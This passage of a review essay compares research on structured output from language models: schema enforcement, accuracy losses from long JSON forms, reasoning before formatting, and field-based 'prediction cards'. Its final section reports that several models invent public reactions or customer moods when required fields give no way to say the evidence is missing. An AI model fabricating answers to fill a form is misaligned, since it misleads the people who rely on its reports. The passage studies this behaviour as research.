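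The proof requires the same prompt, the same reasoning before the answer, and a schema that permits the correct answer. It also assumes that any answer that doesn't fit the format is wrong, so replacing "lower" with "down" counts as an improvement even though the two mean the same to a person. That makes sense if the tool can't process "lower", but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, models solved the last-letter task in ordinary text, and a second model extracted the answer from their reasoning. Allowing only answers of exactly four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for six models. Across the experiments, rules about which answers were possible helped by as much as 17.4%, and more consistently than rules about format alone. They work because they give the software correct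 information about the answer.

Constraining the reasoning itself gave less reliable results. Forcing every reply to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered one model's score on a hard competition by 6.6%. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned inside a JSON field, it solved 77.0% of last-letter problems, compared with 91.6% when it reasoned in text and put only the answer in JSON. But Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned inside the JSON field, solving 78.4% compared with 73.5%.

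Both papers attribute most of the loss to the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that enforcing the format lowered scores slightly, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it raised them, but they scored replies differently. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers in a broken format, so repairing the format couldn't raise the score. Nguyen and colleagues counted such answers as wrong. The stricter rule suits structured actions better, because a tool can't run a malformed action.

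### A calendar call that lost accuracy

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote calendar calls with fields for the date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 calls were valid whether the format was only requested or enforced, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% when it was requested to 48.0% when it was enforced. In one case, the model wrote 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting, and a calendar program would have accepted the call.

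A mask that allows every valid call should have changed almost nothing, because the model was already writing valid calls. So enforcement must have changed something else, perhaps the order of the fields or the spacing, which some decoding programs restrict more tightly than the schema does. Of the 104 wrong calls, 102 were wrong only in the duration, which suggests a fault in this combination of model, schema and software more than a general decline in reasoning. Ray didn't identify the cause, but found elsewhere that another small model's accuracy depended on which decoding program ran it.

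Enforcing the format had much smaller effects in *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested four models on customers' orders. The change in the share of correct orders ranged from −1.7 to +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant change was an increase from 0% to 2% for the smallest model.

### Long forms and spare capacity

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, blames the loss on making a model write fields while it is still working out the answer. In this account, a model that finds the problem manageable has capacity to spare for the format, and a model near its limit doesn't. The main test used 100 hard mathematics problems and a JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. A control prompt asked for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of the form from that of longer instructions:

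| Model | Short prompt to reason | Detailed prose | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | Not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's loss came from reaching the limit of 2,048 tokens, which happened in 49% of its JSON replies. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it left the model's accuracy at 36%, so the limit can't explain its loss.

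Shorter forms lowered scores much less. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o mini scored 59.0% without a form, 58.3% with one reasoning field and an answer, 47.1% with separate fields for the steps, and 36.3% with the long form. Removing the reasoning field hurt GPT-4o most, lowering its score from 58.7% with one reasoning field to 17.0%.

These results help explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fan found a large one. Lee and colleagues requested JSON with a reasoning field and an answer. Haiku did no worse with a form that simple in Fan's tests either, scoring 90.3% with it and 86.0% without a form. The long form, the tight token limit and harder problems probably account for the rest of the difference between the two findings.

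The claim that strong models are unaffected is less certain. Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the long-form test, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, but scores for the other prompts stayed stable, so the change would have had to affect only the long form. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance. Fan didn't test token-by-token enforcement.

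One of Fan's comparisons involves something close to a structured action. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the problems in ordinary text, but only 10% when the software forced it to submit its answer immediately through a function call. It solved 59% when it reasoned in one turn and made the call in the next.

### What the action leaves out

Having the model reason first and format its answer afterwards is therefore the most reliable remedy. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open models, adding a second pass to convert a text answer into the format clearly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and clearly worsened them in two. Letting the model think before its visible reply improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11. The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens and can introduce copying errors, as Tam and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B.

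The drawback is that the action then records only the decision, while the reasoning stays outside the schema. Suppose the model writes about business travel, last year's sales and a new competitor, then fills in "down" and 60. An analyst can't remove the competitor from the calculation by changing a field. Training has the same difficulty, since almost all of AnchorCredit's gain came from crediting reasoning outside the fields.

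A developer could make more of the reasoning checkable by moving it into fields, with one for each consideration and its effect on sales. Fan's long form did roughly this for mathematics, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 23 points. Placing a single free-text reason before the values barely lowered the same model's score, but that reason is not much easier for a program to check than any other rationale. The right balance depends on how well the model keeps its accuracy when filling in long forms.

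### Explanations as testable predictions

Writing reasons in fields might be worth a small loss in reasoning quality if the fields made the reasons more useful. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using explanations of planned machine-learning experiments, such as changing how a program describes molecules before it predicts their activity in a laboratory test. A language model explained what the change would do, and a "prediction card" divided the explanation into six fields: the direction of the effect, its size or range, an intermediate measurement to watch, the conditions in which the change should help, a result that would refute the explanation, and a prediction for a different case.

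The study covered 336 planned experiments. For each, a model forecast the result twice from a description alone, twice with the matching card and twice with a card from another experiment. Two differences measure the value of the explanation:

$$G_{\text{description}} = R_D - R_M \qquad\qquad G_{\text{alignment}} = R_S - R_M$$

Here $R_D$, $R_M$ and $R_S$ are the average errors with the description alone, the matching card and the swapped card. If these were 0.020, 0.015 and 0.019, the matching card would reduce the error by 0.005, and 0.004 of that would depend on having the right card.

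None of the three sets of experiments confirmed the main result. The first was inconclusive, and the other two didn't meet the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. In the molecular experiments, the main criterion was whether cards made the forecast ranges worse, and the data didn't establish that they did. The average error there was 0.02056 with the description, 0.02041 with the matching card and 0.02023 with the swapped card.

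The cards did make repeated forecasts of the molecular experiments more alike. The average gap between two forecasts of the same result fell by 64.5% with the matching card and 59.1% with the swapped one. But forecasts can agree without being accurate. If a card predicts a gain of 0.03 and the true gain is 0.01, two forecasts that copy the card will agree exactly and both be wrong by 0.02. When a second model made forecasts from the same cards, the gap again fell by about 60%, but the average error rose from 0.01823 to 0.02020.

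The swapped card is a weak control because it came from the same change to the same task with a different random seed. The two cards could therefore contain similar predictions, and a card from an unrelated experiment might have had less effect.

The third set, which used 24 tasks with tables of data, showed that converting an explanation into fields can lose much of its content. The model first wrote notes in ordinary text, and a separate step extracted the six fields. The extraction step left 78 of the 144 cards empty, 57 of them because it produced no valid reply. The cards didn't clearly make forecasts more consistent in this set. In a later test, a forecaster read all 144 notes as plain text, and its accuracy didn't improve. That test used a different model, so it can't show whether fields or text work better.

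The forecaster could use a good explanation. In a control experiment, a correct hint about the mechanism reduced its average error from 6.39 to 3.80 percentage points, and a false hint raised it to 8.15. The models' own explanations, however, probably added little that the forecaster couldn't infer from the description. The fields' clearest benefit was making the models' proposals testable. In the first set, 59 of 60 proposals were complete when the prompt asked for a card, compared with none of 60 ordinary proposals.

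### When the right answer doesn't fit

Enforcing a schema can't help if the schema excludes the correct answer, because that answer then has zero probability. Nguyen and colleagues state that their proof depends on the schema allowing the correct answer.

A schema can be too coarse even when every field is sensible. The ticket action has a field for only one event, as does Yang and colleagues' ReasonCast schema, where that field is for the dominant event. Suppose the spring holiday coincides with a football final at the destination. The holiday alone would cut sales by 60%, and the final alone would raise them by 50%. If the effects multiply, the right forecast is 100 × 0.40 × 1.50 = 60 tickets.

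From a baseline of 100, an action that names only the holiday and its usual 60% cut gives a forecast of 40. The model could write a 40% cut instead to get the right forecast of 60, but anyone who reads the log next year would conclude that the holiday reduces sales by 40%. Two separate actions would record both effects, but a consistency rule against overlapping edits would reject the second one. The better fix is a list of events, each with its own effect, and a stated rule for combining them. The model still has to use the list correctly. *When JSON Is Not Enough* points out that a schema can't ensure that a request for one item without onion and one normal item becomes two entries.

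Developers can't anticipate every case, so a schema may need an "other" value with a short text field. For the football final, the model could choose "other" and describe the clash. An exact tool can't calculate with that description, but the software can hold the forecast and send the case to an analyst. If the same description keeps appearing, developers can add a field for it.

The format also needs to let the model decline to answer. On a new route with no sales history, a direction field that permits only "up" and "down" forces a guess. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that had no answer in the input. In one case, the models were asked what people thought, but the input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, without the text of any reply. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of cases when it answered in ordinary text. It invented one every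 time when it had to fill in required fields, but never when the fields allowed "insufficient evidence".

The extra option didn't help every model. All nine open models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Enforcement didn't change this. In 203 enforced replies from five open models, none used the option in the three most important fields. Twelve replies used it for the level of controversy, after inventing the public's mood, the main themes and a typical reaction.

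The type of field also made a difference. Given a support call with no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases, because that field accepted only a value from a list. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available.

Refusing to fill in the form is honest, but it can stop the software. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose in all 40 tests with required fields about the post, and a parser would treat those replies as errors. On the support calls, Claude Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A schema can include such a status, much as ReasonCast includes an option that leaves the forecast unchanged. For models that don't use the status, the software has to decide whether there is enough data, for example by checking that the route has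 sales history before requesting a direction.
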